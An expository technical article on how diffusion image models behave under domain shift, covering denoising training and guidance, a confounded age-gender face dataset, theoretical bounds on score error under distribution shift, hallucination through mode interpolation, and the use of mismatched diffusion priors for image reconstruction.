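# Generative image models under domain shift and confounded training data

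## How diffusion models learn, and how deployment can differ from training

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates an image by starting from random numbers and removing noise over many small steps. Stable Diffusion, a widely used diffusion model, makes images from written descriptions. Researchers also use diffusion models to sharpen, complete or reconstruct images from partial measurements. All of these models learn from a training set. If nearly all the old people in that set are men, the model learns to associate old age with being male, as well as with wrinkles and grey hair. This becomes a problem when someone uses the model where the association does not hold, or where the images, the prompts or the model itself have changed since training. Domain shift is the general term for a difference between the training distribution and the distribution in use.

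### Learning to remove noise

Training requires noisy images, which are easy to make. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, the paper that showed the method could produce high-quality pictures, take a training image $x_0$ and add Gaussian noise to it in 1,000 steps. Step $t$ shrinks the current image slightly and adds noise with variance $\beta_t$, which rises linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02. Nobody has to run the steps one at a time, because the result of the first $t$ steps has a closed form:

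$$x_t = a_t x_0 + s_t \varepsilon, \qquad a_t^2 = \prod_{r=1}^{t} (1-\beta_r), \qquad s_t^2 = 1 - a_t^2,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise of the same size as the image. After one step the image is almost clean. After 1,000 steps the schedule multiplies out to a weight $a_t$ of about 0.006, so practically nothing of the picture remains.

Training then repeats a short loop. Draw an image, a step number and some noise; mix them; let the network $\varepsilon_\theta$ guess the noise from the mixture; adjust the network's weights to reduce the squared error. The loss is

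$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x_0, t, \varepsilon}\, \big\| \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t) \big\|^2 .$$

Ho and colleagues derived this from a bound on the likelihood of the data and then dropped the weights that the bound attaches to the different noise levels. Without those weights, training concentrates less on nearly clean images and more on the harder, noisier ones. The change mattered a good deal in practice. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, their noise-predicting network reached a Fréchet inception distance of 3.17 with the simplified loss and 13.51 with the full bound. (This distance compares generated with real images in the features of an image classifier, and lower is better.)

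The network cannot recover the exact noise from a single noisy image, since many different clean images could have produced it. Under a squared error, the optimal network outputs the average $\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon \mid x_t]$, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses. This average runs over the training images, each weighted in proportion to how common it is in the training set and how well it fits $x_t$. When the noise is light, only a few images fit, so the average depends mainly on fit. When the noise is heavy, almost every image fits, so the average depends mainly on how common each image is, and the network learns the make-up of the dataset.

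There is a second way to describe the same quantity, and most of the theory uses it. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, define the score as the gradient of the log-density, $\nabla_{x} \log p(x)$. For a noisy image $x_t$ it gives the direction in which that image would become more probable. The score is just a rescaled noise prediction:

$$\nabla_{x_t} \log p_t(x_t) = -\frac{1}{s_t}\, \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon \mid x_t].$$

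So predicting the noise and learning the score are the same task. Tweedie's formula also converts the score into an estimate of the clean image, $\mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x_t] = (x_t + s_t^2\, \nabla \log p_t(x_t))/a_t$. The score determines the density, so a network with the correct score at every noise level would have learned the training distribution exactly. Real networks make errors, and these tend to be uneven. Lai and colleagues point out that score estimates are less reliable where data are sparse. The loss is an average over training images, so a large error on an uncommon kind of image adds little to it.

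To generate a picture, one runs the process backwards. Draw pure noise $x_T$, then for $t = T, \dots, 1$ compute

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}} \left( x_t - \frac{\beta_t}{s_t}\, \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t) \right) + \sqrt{\beta_t}\, z ,$$

where $z$ is fresh noise, set to zero at the last step. Each step subtracts a little of the predicted noise, rescales, and puts some randomness back, which is why different runs end in different images. The distribution of images that the model treats as plausible before any prompt or measurement comes in is its prior.

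### Conditioning and guidance

To control what the image shows, developers give the network an extra input $c$ during training, either a label such as "old" or a piece of text. A separate network, the text encoder, turns the text into a list of vectors that the denoising network takes as input. Stable Diffusion also uses latent diffusion, which saves a great deal of computation by denoising a compressed version of the image. An autoencoder, trained beforehand, compresses each image into a much smaller array and later converts the denoised array back into pixels. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on far less data and often for a new purpose.

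Most text-to-image systems then exaggerate the effect of the prompt with a rule called classifier-free guidance. In training, developers replace $c$ with an empty condition $\varnothing$ in about one example in ten, so that a single network learns both the conditional and the unconditional score. In sampling, they combine the two with a weight $\omega$:

$$s_\omega(x_t, c) = \omega\, s(x_t, c) + (1-\omega)\, s(x_t, \varnothing).$$

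At $\omega = 0$ the prompt has no effect, and at $\omega = 1$ the sampler uses the plain conditional score. Above 1 it extrapolates past the conditional score, away from the unconditional one. By Bayes' rule, the difference between the two scores is $\nabla \log p_t(c \mid x_t)$. At each noise level, the guided score is therefore the score of a density proportional to $p_t(x_t)\, p_t(c \mid x_t)^{\omega}$. Raising $\omega$ shifts probability from borderline images to those more recognisably "$c$", so samples match the prompt better but vary less.

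The weight plays no part in training, so whoever runs the model chooses it. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2026) finds that raising the weight, written there as $w = \omega - 1$, also tends to raise the share of images that follow the training set's dominant association.

### A face dataset in four cells

One of that study's datasets, Biased Flickr-Faces-HQ (BFFHQ), is a convenient running example. It is a collection of face photographs in which age and gender are deliberately correlated. 95% of the images labeled "young" show women, and 95% of those labeled "old" show men. (One of the study's plots on these faces shows 99.5% instead; the example here uses 95% throughout.) Suppose there are equal numbers of young and old faces. The training distribution then has four cells, one for each combination of age and gender.

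| Combination | Share in training | Per 10,000 images | Uniform target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young woman | 0.475 | 4,750 | 0.25 |
| Old man | 0.475 | 4,750 | 0.25 |
| Young man | 0.025 | 250 | 0.25 |
| Old woman | 0.025 | 250 | 0.25 |

Young women and old men are the majority combinations, and young men and old women are the minority combinations. Many papers call these "bias-aligned" and "bias-conflicting" instead. Half the faces are young and half are female, so the dataset would look balanced to anyone who checked age and gender separately. The imbalance appears only in the joint table, where age and gender have a correlation of 0.9.

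The uniform target is a choice about what the generator should do, and it is a natural one if users should be able to vary age and gender independently. It isn't an estimate of any real population, in which old women may well outnumber old men.

*CoInD* (Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) describes how such tables can arise when attributes that vary independently in the world become dependent in the dataset because of how someone selected the samples. For example, a picture agency's archive might consist mostly of young actresses and elderly male politicians. Age doesn't cause gender there, but knowing one lets you guess the other. A common cause or selection effect that makes otherwise independent attributes dependent is a confounder, and the resulting association is a spurious correlation if it fails to hold where people use the model. If the attributes were independent, each cell of the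 face table would hold $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ of the total. The planted selection moves another 0.225 of the total into each majority cell.

The noise-prediction loss does not correct this imbalance. When a training image labeled "old" is so noisy that it shows no visible trace of gender, the optimal denoiser averages over the old faces in the training set, where men outnumber women 19 to 1. A model that learned the data perfectly would therefore produce a woman in one of every twenty "old" faces.

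Whether a minority cell contains few images or none matters a lot. The support of a dataset is the set of attribute combinations that occur in it. In the face example the support is complete, because the 10,000 images include some old women, though only 250. Their images enter the loss, and a developer can give them more weight by counting each one several times. If the collectors had found no old women, there would be no images to reweight. The loss would also put no constraint on the network's output for the condition "old, woman", so the result would depend entirely on how the network generalised from young women and old men.

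Gaudi and colleagues measured the gap on coloured handwritten digits. They trained one model on all pairs of digit and colour in equal numbers, another on all pairs in unequal numbers, and a third on only a subset of the pairs. They then requested every pair from each model, specifying digit and colour together, and checked the output with classifiers. The first two models produced the requested pair in 99.98% of cases, and the third in 33.14%, averaged over all pairs. Digits are a very easy domain, and checking digit and colour reveals little about variety or finer detail, so I would not take the 99.98% as proof that rare combinations are harmless in photographs of people. The third model's failure on missing pairs is harder to dismiss, because its training data included every digit and every colour and lacked only some of the pairs.

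A model can also amplify or weaken a correlation in its training data instead of reproducing it. When a model is asked for equal numbers of "young" and "old" faces, it has reproduced the correlation if 95% of the faces fall in the two majority cells, as in the training data, amplified it if 98% do, and weakened it if 90% do. Roos and colleagues use this share as their measure of bias, and they warn that claims of amplification often rest on the wrong baseline. For instance, comparing generated images with employment statistics can show that the images are stereotyped, but not whether the training set was just as stereotyped.

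The measured percentage can differ from the model's true percentage for two reasons. With 1,000 generated images, chance alone can shift a true 95% by about 1.4 points in either direction. A person or a model also has to judge the gender in each picture, and may get it wrong. Roos and colleagues used a model that answers questions about images. If such a model mislabeled 3% of images at random, an image generator that reproduced the 95% exactly would score 92.3% and seem to have reduced the bias.

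A model can miss the uniform target by a wide margin without any amplification. If it reproduces the training distribution perfectly, old women still make up only 0.025 of its output, compared with 0.25 in the target.

### Four ways in which use departs from training

The images can differ. This matters most when the model serves as a prior for reconstruction. Someone has a blurred or incomplete measurement $y$ and wants the clean image behind it. As Lai and colleagues lay out, the score for that task splits into two parts:

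$$\nabla \log p_t(x_t \mid y) = \nabla \log p_t(x_t) + \nabla \log p_t(y \mid x_t).$$

When a diffusion model is used to reconstruct an image from a measurement, each step combines what the model learned about images in training with a correction towards the measurement. If the model learned from studio portraits and the measurement comes from a security camera, the model steers the result towards the wrong kind of picture. The portraits influence the result more when the measurement determines less of the image.

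Users' prompts can differ from training captions even when the pictures they want are like those in the training data. Training captions are often long and specific, while users tend to type a few words. Because of this mismatch, Roos and colleagues did not estimate how many of the "lawyers" in Stable Diffusion's training data are men. They report only how the share of men in the generated images changes with the sampler's settings.

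The frequencies of attribute combinations can differ between training and deployment. Old women, for example, still look as they do in the training set, but the frequency of each combination changes from the training column of the table to the target column. In symbols, $p(\text{image} \mid \text{age}, \text{gender})$ stays fixed and $p(\text{age}, \text{gender})$ changes.

Finally, the deployed model can differ from the original because someone altered it after its first training. A company might fine-tune it on product photographs, tune it towards images that raters like, or edit its weights to remove a concept. The images then change even if the users and prompts stay the same. Any test results for the original model, including those for fairness or safety, then apply to a model that is no longer in use.

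Real deployments usually combine several of these changes. Distinguishing them still helps, because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. For example, giving the 250 old women more weight corrects the frequencies in the table but adds no security-camera footage.

Many alterations of the last kind are meant for alignment, which for image models means tuning or steering them to produce pictures people prefer, represent groups fairly and avoid harmful content. Alignment has its own training data. For preferences, these are prompts, each with two images and a judgement about which is better. Developers either use the judgements to fit a reward model, a network that scores images as the raters would, or tune the generator directly on the pairs. In both cases the loss is an average over the collected prompts and pairs, and it only compares images for the same prompt. If no rater compared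 two pictures of old women, the data don't show which picture of an old woman is better, and the tuned model has to extrapolate from judgements about other faces. Lai and colleagues note that pairs from models close to the intended one make the learned reward more reliable where it will be used. But tuning changes the images the model produces, so even well-chosen pairs can stop being representative of its output.

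Fairness and safety work has the same limit. Someone has to choose which prompts to correct, which attributes to balance and what proportions to aim for, and a correction fitted to "a photo of a doctor" may not work for "a surgeon at the end of a night shift".

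## How the error grows as the deployment distribution moves away

A diffusion model trained on studio portraits will make larger errors on security camera footage, and how much larger depends on how different the two kinds of image are. *Robustness of Diffusion Models under Distribution Shift* (Luo, Chada and colleagues, 2026) works out this relation for an idealised diffusion model. Its error bound has a part due to the finite training set, which shrinks as the set grows, and a part due to the shift itself, which more data from the original source does not reduce.

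### Score error under a bounded shift

The training images come from a reference distribution $p_0$, and the images in use come from another distribution $q_0$. Luo and colleagues measure the gap between the two with the Wasserstein distance $W_2(p_0, q_0)$. To compute it, pair the images of one distribution with those of the other so that the average squared distance within pairs is as small as possible, then take the square root of that average. Distance here means ordinary Euclidean distance between two lists of pixel values. The developer doesn't know $q_0$, only that it lies within some radius $\varepsilon$ of $p_0$. (The letter $\varepsilon$ now stands for this radius, and $z$ for the noise.)

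Noise enters much as in ordinary diffusion training, but in continuous time:

$$x_t = a_t x_0 + s_t z, \qquad a_t = e^{-t/2}, \qquad s_t^2 = 1 - e^{-t}.$$

This turns $p_0$ into $p_t$ and $q_0$ into $q_t$. A model $\hat s$, learned from $n$ samples of $p_0$, must now match the score of $q_t$ on noisy images from $q_t$. At diffusion time $t$, its mean squared error is

$$e_t(q_0) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\hat s(x_t,t)-\nabla\log q_t(x_t)\big\|^2,$$

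where the average runs over noisy images $x_t$ from $q_t$ and over training sets. The risk is this error averaged over diffusion times, for the worst $q_0$ within the radius:

$$R_\varepsilon(\hat s) = \sup_{W_2(q_0,p_0)\le\varepsilon}\; \frac{1}{T-t_0}\int_{t_0}^{T} e_t(q_0)\, dt.$$

Generation runs from $T$ down to $t_0 > 0$, just short of a clean image.

Stopping short matters, because without noise the error could be infinite. Suppose $p_0$ contains a single image $x_0$ and $q_0$ a single, slightly different image $y_0$. However close these are, the two distributions have nothing in common, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how badly one distribution accounts for samples from another, is infinite. Noise turns each image into a Gaussian cloud. The clouds overlap, and their divergence is $a_t^2\|x_0-y_0\|^2/(2s_t^2)$. Applying this to every pair in the best pairing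 gives, for whole distributions,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q_t\,\|\,p_t) \le \frac{W_2^2(p_0,q_0)}{2(e^t-1)}.$$

For small $t$ the denominator is about $2t$, so halving the noise variance doubles the bound. A small difference between images is easier to detect when there is less noise. The hard diffusion times are therefore the early ones, which have little noise and come last in generation.

The step from divergence to score uses an identity: as $t$ grows, the divergence falls, and its rate of fall at each $t$ equals half the mean squared difference between the two scores at that $t$. The squared score difference, summed from $t_0$ to $T$, is therefore at most twice the divergence at $t_0$. Luo and colleagues then add the error of learning $p_0$ from samples and obtain

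$$R_\varepsilon(\hat s) \le \frac{2\varepsilon^2}{(T-t_0)\,\tau_0} + \frac{C}{(n+1)(T-t_0)\,\tau_0^{d/2}}, \qquad \tau_0 = e^{t_0}-1 \approx t_0,$$

where $d$ is the number of pixel values and $C$ depends on $d$ and on how widely the training images spread. The first term is the cost of the shift, of order $\varepsilon^2/(t_0(T-t_0))$. Doubling the shift quadruples it, and $n$ doesn't appear in it.

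No method can improve on that order of worst-case error. For training images spread uniformly over a cube, Luo and colleagues prove that every estimator has a worst-case risk of at least $(e^{-4/9}/2592)\,\varepsilon^2/(t_0(T-t_0))$, provided that $t_0 \le 1/(16\pi^2)$, $2t_0 \le T$ and $\varepsilon \le \sqrt{t_0}$. A result that matches the best achievable worst case is called a minimax result. The training samples come from $p_0$ regardless of the deployment distribution $q_0$, so they carry no information about the direction of the shift. The bound does not apply to a developer who also has measurements from the new domain, even corrupted ones, because the developer can use them to estimate the shift.

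The second term depends heavily on the dimension $d$. At $\tau_0 = 0.005$, the factor $\tau_0^{-d/2}$ is about 2,800 in three dimensions and 300 billion in ten, and a small colour picture has thousands of dimensions. Luo and colleagues reduce this dependence for training images that lie in an unknown linear subspace of known dimension $k \ge 2$. They use half of the samples to find the subspace and project the other half onto it, so $k$ replaces $d$ in the exponent. The shift term doesn't change, because the deployment images may lie outside the subspace. Real photographs don't lie in a linear subspace, and extending the result to curved surfaces is still an open problem.

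### A worked example and a small simulation

We take $t_0 = 0.005$, $T = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, which meet the conditions for the lower bound. The table bounds the KL divergence between the images a sampler produces at $t_0$ and deployment images with the same slight noise.

| Quantity | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Shift part of the KL bound | $\varepsilon^2/\tau_0$ | 0.50 |
| Shift part of the score-risk bound | $2\varepsilon^2/((T-t_0)\tau_0)$ | 0.20 |
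| Proven lower bound on the score risk | $(e^{-4/9}/2592)\,\varepsilon^2/(t_0(T-t_0))$ | 0.000025 |

The two bounds on the score risk differ by a factor of about 8,000. Both scale the same way with $\varepsilon$, $t_0$ and $T$, so we know from the theory how the risk grows but not how large it is. A factor of two in the upper bound comes from a step in the proof that allows for errors in learning $p_0$. If the developer knew $p_0$ exactly, the upper values would drop to 0.25 and 0.10.

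The example also stops earlier than real samplers do. The first noising step of Ho and colleagues has variance 0.0001, which corresponds to $t_0 \approx 0.0001$. With that $t_0$ and the same $\varepsilon$, the shift part of the KL bound is 25.

Luo and colleagues checked their formulas on a case small enough to compute almost exactly. The reference distribution has four points in three dimensions, with weights of 45, 30, 15 and 10%. They moved all four points together by a distance $\varepsilon$ in each of twelve directions and recorded the worst error, for 23 values of $\varepsilon$ up to 0.2 and for training sets of 5,000, 500,000 and 50 million samples. With no shift, the error fell roughly as $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of training samples. More data also lowered the error when the shift was small. At larger shifts, most of the error came from the shift and grew as $\varepsilon^2$.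 Every measured error stayed below the upper bound. According to the formulas, the error from the shift overtakes the estimation error at $\varepsilon \approx 0.05$ with 5,000 samples and at $\varepsilon \approx 0.0005$ with 50 million, so with a large training set even tiny shifts become the main source of error.

The simulation used $t_0 = 0.05$, which is too large for the lower bound to apply, and its shifts were plain translations. Its results support the upper bound but do not narrow the gap of 8,000.

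### What distance in pixels misses

For photographs, a radius of 0.05 is tiny. A 64×64 colour image has 12,288 values, usually scaled from −1 to 1. Adding $c$ to every value moves the image by about $111c$, so $\varepsilon = 0.05$ corresponds to brightening it by about one seventeenth of one of the 256 brightness levels. Brightening it by one full level, which nobody would notice, gives $\varepsilon \approx 0.87$ and raises the KL part from 0.50 to about 150.

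Changes in the frequency of attribute combinations fare worse. Going from the face dataset's 95% correlation to the uniform target means moving 45% of the probability from majority to minority cells. If the faces in each pair that changes cells are 50 units apart, which is plausible at this size, then $\varepsilon$ is about 34 and the KL part exceeds 200,000. Yet the true divergence is easy to calculate, because the faces within each cell stay the same:

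$$0.5\ln\frac{0.25}{0.475} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.25}{0.025} \approx 0.83,$$

and adding noise can only lower it. So the Wasserstein bound holds here but is useless. If the training set had no old women at all, the direct calculation would give infinity. The Wasserstein bound would stay finite, but it would reveal nothing about how a network handles an unseen pair of attributes.

The theory doesn't cover prompts. It has no condition $c$, text encoder or guidance, so $\varepsilon$ doesn't include any mismatch between users' prompts and training captions.

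The theory also does not describe a trained network. The estimator that achieves the bound puts a spike at each training image, adds a broad Gaussian "blanket" weighted as $M$ extra samples to keep the density from getting too close to zero, and computes the score of the noised mixture. Sampling with this score returns a slightly noisy copy of a training image or, with probability $M/(n+M)$, a draw from the blanket. Luo and colleagues show that a network could represent this score, but not that ordinary training would find it. Finding it would be undesirable, because people use image generators to get new images.

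### Where a trained denoiser has to extrapolate

Even without any shift, most inputs a denoiser receives during generation are unlike those in training. *Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2025) traces this to the geometry of noise. In $d$ dimensions, Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ almost always has a length close to $s\sqrt{d}$, so the noisy versions of a training image lie on a thin shell around it. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the shells of different images barely overlap except under the heaviest noise. Within a shell, the correct score points back to the image at the centre.

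When Song and colleagues generated images with SiT-XL, a large diffusion model, the intermediate images left the shells after a few steps. The network then received inputs for which it had no training target. Song and colleagues also compared SiT models of four sizes with the exact score of the training set. Larger models matched this score more closely inside the shells but deviated further from it outside. A model that matched it everywhere would only reproduce training images, so the deviation outside the shells also makes new images possible.

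Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, measured how much worse denoisers do on held-out images from the same source as the training set. The gap was widest at intermediate noise levels, and it grew with longer training, larger models and smaller datasets. This is compatible with the finding that the early times are the hard ones, because that finding concerns score error, while Kaiser and Kollmann measure the error in the reconstructed clean image. Multiplying the squared image error by $a_t^2/s_t^4$ gives the squared score error. This factor is about 0.9 at $t = 1$ and 40,000 at $t = 0.005$, so an error too small to see in the picture can dominate the score risk.

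They also built a toy model in which the training points sit on a circle. The exact denoiser draws every sample to one of these points. When they blurred the training distribution to imitate an imperfect network, samples settled around the circle between the points. A generator should do this as long as the space between training points belongs to the true distribution.

### Interpolation between modes

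The error does not always grow as the deployment distribution moves away. In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) proposed mode interpolation as the reason image generators draw hands with six fingers. A mode is a region where the data cluster. Between two separate modes, the true score switches abruptly from pointing at one to pointing at the other. A network learns a smoother version of this jump, so some samples land in the gap. Aithal and colleagues call these samples hallucinations, meaning that they lie where the true distribution has practically no probability.

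"Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation" draws its clearest evidence from one-dimensional data with three narrow clusters, at 1, 2 and 3. Of 100 million samples from a diffusion model trained on 50,000 points, some fell between the clusters, where the training set had none. These samples became rarer with more training data, and also when the third cluster was moved from 3 to 4. They disappeared when the true score replaced the network's estimate. On a grid of 25 clusters, interpolation occurred only between nearest neighbours.

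The evidence for images is more indirect. Aithal and colleagues trained a model on simple pictures with at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon each, and about 5% of the pictures it generated contained the same shape twice. A picture with two squares is not a pixel-by-pixel blend of two training pictures, so the researchers looked for interpolation in the network's internal representation. In a two-dimensional map of that representation, the pictures with repeated shapes lay between two groups of normal ones. Such maps distort distances, so this is suggestive at best. A model trained on 5,000 photographs of hands also produced extra and missing fingers, but nobody knows the true score for hands, so the decisive test from one dimension can't be run on them.

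Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, tested the explanation by making the score smoother on purpose. On one-dimensional clusters, both stronger regularisation of the network's weights and a smaller training set smoothed the score, and both increased the number of samples in the gaps. On photographs of hands, the error in the score accounted for 44% of the variation in hallucinations. They also derive a minimum for the model's density at a distance $\delta$ from the data,

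$$p_\theta(x) \ge C_b \exp\left(-S\delta - \tfrac{L}{2}\delta^2\right),$$

where $C_b$ is the lowest density at the edge of the data region, $S$ is the largest size of the score and $L$ is the fastest rate at which it changes. A smooth score has a small $L$, which guarantees some leakage into the gaps. A larger $L$ lowers the guaranteed minimum but doesn't force the density itself down, so the formula alone can't show that sharpening helps. The experiments do: an added training penalty on smoothness cut hallucinations by up to about a quarter.

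Interpolation is sometimes useful. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) cites work in which guidance produced intermediate attributes that users wanted but the training data lacked. Whether a sample that falls in a gap in the training data is creative or wrong depends on the true distribution, which the training set only partly covers.

### Accidental correlations in small datasets

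Unrealistic images may also come from chance correlations in the training data. In a few hundred pictures, distant pixels will appear related because there are far more pairs of pixels than pictures. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsely Supervised Diffusion*, argue that denoisers learn these correlations and then produce images whose parts look right but don't fit together. Their remedy, which takes a few lines of code, is to ignore the error on a random fraction $\eta$ of the pixels at each training step, where $\eta$ can be as high as 98%.

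They justify this with the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the pixels. Setting a random fraction $\eta$ of each image's pixels to zero changes it to

$$\tilde\Sigma = (1-\eta)^2\,\Sigma + \eta(1-\eta)\,\mathrm{diag}(\Sigma),$$

which multiplies the correlation between any two pixels by $1-\eta$. With $\eta = 0.8$, a correlation of 0.5 becomes 0.1. There are two difficulties with this argument. A real correlation, such as that between a person's two eyes, shrinks by the same factor as an accidental one. And the formula describes images with missing pixels, whereas the method leaves pixels out of the loss. Averaged over random masks, that loss is just $1-\eta$ times the ordinary one and has the same minimum. Any benefit probably comes from the course of training, for instance from noisier updates that make it harder to fit individual images.

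The experiments are more convincing than the derivation. Zhao and colleagues trained models with and without masking on 500 pictures of squares and triangles, then generated 5,000 pictures from each model. Stray specks appeared in 3,899 pictures without masking and in 792 with it. Among 1,000 generated hands, the number with six fingers fell from 26 to 8 with masking, while the number with four rose from 9 to 14. The combined number fell from 35 to 22, which could be chance with only one model of each kind, but the drop in six-fingered hands is harder to attribute to chance. On ten points from a two-dimensional Gaussian, where the true score is known, masking cut the mean score error from 3.65 to 2.78.

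The gains are largest where data are scarce, as expected if chance correlations were the cause. With 10,000 celebrity faces, masking improved the Fréchet inception distance from 13.72 to 5.10, and the generated faces were also farther from their nearest training images. On the full ImageNet, the distance improved only from 4.98 to 4.83.

More data weakens accidental correlations, but collecting more faces in the same way would not weaken the correlation between age and gender in the face dataset.

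## Reconstructing and translating images with a model from the wrong domain

The shift bound concerned a model that generates images from noise alone. In reconstruction, the model also receives a measurement, such as a blurred photograph or a scan taken from too few angles. A good enough measurement can make up for training on the wrong kind of image.

### What a measurement leaves open

An inverse problem is the task of recovering an unknown image $x$ from

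$$y = A(x) + n,$$

where the forward operator $A$ describes how the measurement comes about (it may blur, hide or project the image) and $n$ is noise. Usually many different images would give almost the same $y$, and Bayes' rule ranks them. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the posterior, meaning the distribution of images given the measurement, is

$$p(x \mid y) \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|y - A(x)\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) p(x).$$

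The exponential is larger for images that fit the measurement better, and $p(x)$ is the prior, here a diffusion model. In directions that $A$ does not measure, the exponential is constant, so the prior alone determines how the posterior varies.

For example, suppose that two pixels both have mean 0 and variance 1 under the prior, with correlation $\rho$, and that we measure only the first, obtaining $y$ with noise variance $\sigma^2$. The best estimates are then $y/(1+\sigma^2)$ for the first pixel and $\rho y/(1+\sigma^2)$ for the second. As the noise shrinks, the first estimate approaches $y$ regardless of the prior, but the second approaches $\rho y$. If $\rho$ is wrong for the images being reconstructed, measuring the first pixel more accurately doesn't correct the resulting error in the second.

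Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Diffusion Priors Can Still Achieve Strong Inverse-Problem Performance*, work out how much measurement it takes to override a prior. They simplify the prior to $M$ candidate images, each with some Gaussian variation around it, and treat different priors as different weights on the same candidates. Let $m$ be the number of measured values. For each candidate, compute half the squared mismatch with the measurement, scaled by the expected variation. If the best candidate beats every other by at least $\delta$ per measured value, and no weight is more than $C$ times another, then

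$$P(\text{posterior selects a wrong candidate}) \;\le\; C\,M\,e^{-\delta m}.$$

The prior enters only through $C$, while the exponential shrinks with every additional measured value.

In the face dataset, old men outnumber old women 19 to 1. If the true image shows an old woman and each measured value favours her by $\delta = 0.01$, the odds of reconstructing a man after $m$ values are $19e^{-0.01m}$. These odds fall below 1 to 1 once $m$ reaches 295, and a 64×64 colour image has 12,288 values. But if the training set had no old women, $C$ would be infinite and the bound would guarantee nothing.

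To check that real images are this distinguishable, Jia and colleagues hid 70% of the pixels in photographs and looked for the closest other image in the same dataset. For celebrity faces, with pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, the closest other image's mean squared error on the visible pixels was on average 0.22 higher than the true image's, and always at least 0.11 higher. That gap is wide, but the test compared different photographs, not versions of one photograph that differ in a small detail. A mole or a small tumour changes only a few pixels, and measuring the rest of the image more densely adds almost no evidence about it.

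The gap also closes if the missing pixels form one large block, because many images agree on everything outside it. With extreme enlargement, the problem is instead that $m$ is small. A 256×256 colour image with 70% of its pixels hidden provides about 59,000 values, while a version reduced 16-fold in each direction provides 768.

### Reconstructing faces with a model of bedrooms

Jia and colleagues tested the theory with deliberately weak models of faces, bedrooms and churches. Their sampler takes three denoising steps instead of 1,000, so without a measurement it produces only a blurry image. They treat this sampler as a fixed function $G$ from starting noise $z$ to an image, and search for the $z$ that minimises $\|A(G(z)) - y\|^2$. They keep $z$ at the length typical of Gaussian noise, and use a held-out part of the measurement to stop the search before the image starts to fit the measurement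 noise.

Papers in this area often report two metrics. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is $-10\log_{10}$ of the mean squared error for pixel values between 0 and 1, so a gain of 1 dB means about a fifth less squared error. LPIPS compares the features that a classification network computes for two images. It is more sensitive than PSNR to realistic texture, and lower values are better.

With randomly missing pixels, the face model reconstructed faces at 33.78 dB and the bedroom model at 32.76 dB. For fourfold enlargement, they reached 31.27 and 30.34 dB. Both models beat diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), a widely used solver that adds a correction towards the measurement to each denoising step. DPS reached 31.98 dB and 26.82 dB on the two tasks, even with a full 1,000-step face model. The gap of about 1 dB between the face and bedroom models isolates the effect of the domain, whereas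 the comparison with DPS also changes the solver. LPIPS worsened more in some cases. On churches with missing pixels, replacing the church model with the face model raised it from 0.23 to 0.36.

A bedroom model helps with faces because neighbouring pixels are related in much the same way in most photographs, and these local regularities are enough to fill a small gap from the pixels around it. At a distance of eight pixels, Jia and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.76 in samples from the three-step bedroom model and 0.81 in samples from a 20-step face model. They also report a correlation of 0.9987 between the two curves of correlation against distance, but any two curves that fall smoothly would score high on that, so the individual values are better evidence.

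Visible pixels around a large gap are not enough for the face model to fill it correctly. When the researchers hid a square 0.6 times the width and height of a church photograph, the model filled it with something resembling a face. The square covers 36% of the image, about half as much as the random masks, but those masks left visible pixels close to every gap. At 16-fold enlargement all methods failed, though DPS with its full church model still produced the more convincing pictures.

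### The stability benchmark

A less favourable picture comes from Denker, Hertrich and Neumayer (2026), in *A Stability Benchmark of Generative Regularizers for Inverse Problems*, who compared diffusion priors with much smaller learned regularisers. A regulariser $R$ penalises implausible images, and the reconstruction minimises

$$\tfrac12\|Ax-y\|^2 + \lambda R(x).$$

A regulariser $R$ also acts as a prior, with $R = -\log p$, but a small regulariser captures little beyond smoothness and edges. The weakly convex ridge regulariser (WCRR) has about 10,000 parameters and the least squares residual (LSR) has 4 million, compared with 80 million for the diffusion models.

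For photographs, they trained on CelebA-HQ (celebrity faces) and tested on CelebA-HQ, FFHQ (more varied human faces) and AFHQ (animal faces). The table gives PSNR in dB, then LPIPS, for DPS and WCRR.

| Task | DPS, CelebA-HQ | DPS, AFHQ | WCRR, CelebA-HQ | WCRR, AFHQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deblurring | 30.28 / 0.056 | 25.74 / 0.275 | 30.60 / 0.166 | 27.46 / 0.303 |
| Randomly missing pixels | 32.86 / 0.038 | 27.81 / 0.148 | 33.33 / 0.092 | 29.50 / 0.158 |
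| Twofold enlargement | 28.72 / 0.070 | 24.81 / 0.329 | 29.45 / 0.303 | 26.50 / 0.492 |
| Fourfold enlargement | 25.84 / 0.097 | 21.97 / 0.438 | 25.29 / 0.486 | 23.48 / 0.674 |

On the celebrity faces, DPS produced far more realistic images at a similar PSNR. On animals, WCRR's PSNR was 1.5 to 1.7 dB higher in every task, and DPS's LPIPS advantage nearly vanished for deblurring and missing pixels. The change to FFHQ was milder, but DPS still lost 2.1 to 3.0 dB and its LPIPS about doubled.

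The wrong prior causes only part of the loss on animals, because fur is also harder to reconstruct than skin. A version of LSR trained on general photographs, which should not particularly favour human faces, also lost 2.1 to 3.6 dB between CelebA-HQ and AFHQ. DPS lost 3.9 to 5.1 dB. Subtracting LSR's loss from that of DPS on each task leaves roughly 0.7 to 1.8 dB attributable to the prior.

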